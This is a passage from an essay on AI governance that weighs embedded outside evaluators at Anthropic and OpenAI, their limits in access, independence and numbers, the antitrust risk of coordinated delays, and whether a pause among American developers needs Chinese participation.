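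Rivals don't need all of that evidence, however. An evaluator working inside every company could tell each one only whether the others were complying. But developers may be reluctant to give one organization so much access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic also keeps the embedded team's work separate from METR staff who collaborate with the company on other projects.

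The evaluators' independence and numbers are also in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and Reuters found that both had earlier sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but argues that the access falls short of what Anthropic promised. He also worries that audits will be ineffective if companies that do badly face no consequences.

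A small team could verify a simple agreement, such as one not to start a training run before a set date. Checking whether a developer has looked hard enough for misalignment is much harder. Developers that want to rely on outside evaluators may therefore have to agree on delays, the kind of cooperation with the greatest antitrust risk.

### Chinese developers

An agreement among American companies, like a national law, would leave Chinese developers free to continue. If the one rival outside the agreement in the earlier table is Chinese, the developer's threshold is 11 percent, or 2.7 percent if the developer also counts the danger from its American rivals' models.

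Including Chinese developers would require agreement between governments that distrust each other. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, 20 countries called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

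Embedded evaluators are an unlikely solution, since neither the US nor the Chinese government would readily let the other's experts into its leading laboratories. A hotline for reporting AI incidents would be less demanding, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish one with China. Its warnings could reveal a shared danger and build some trust, but they wouldn't show whether either side was secretly speeding up development.

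American developers may not need China's participation for a short pause. If Chinese companies are several months behind, a pause of a few weeks is unlikely to let them take the lead. If the pause gave them only a 0.1 percent chance of taking the lead and every American rival took part, the developer's threshold would be 2.8 percent. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to justify on this basis, because it could last longer than the American lead.
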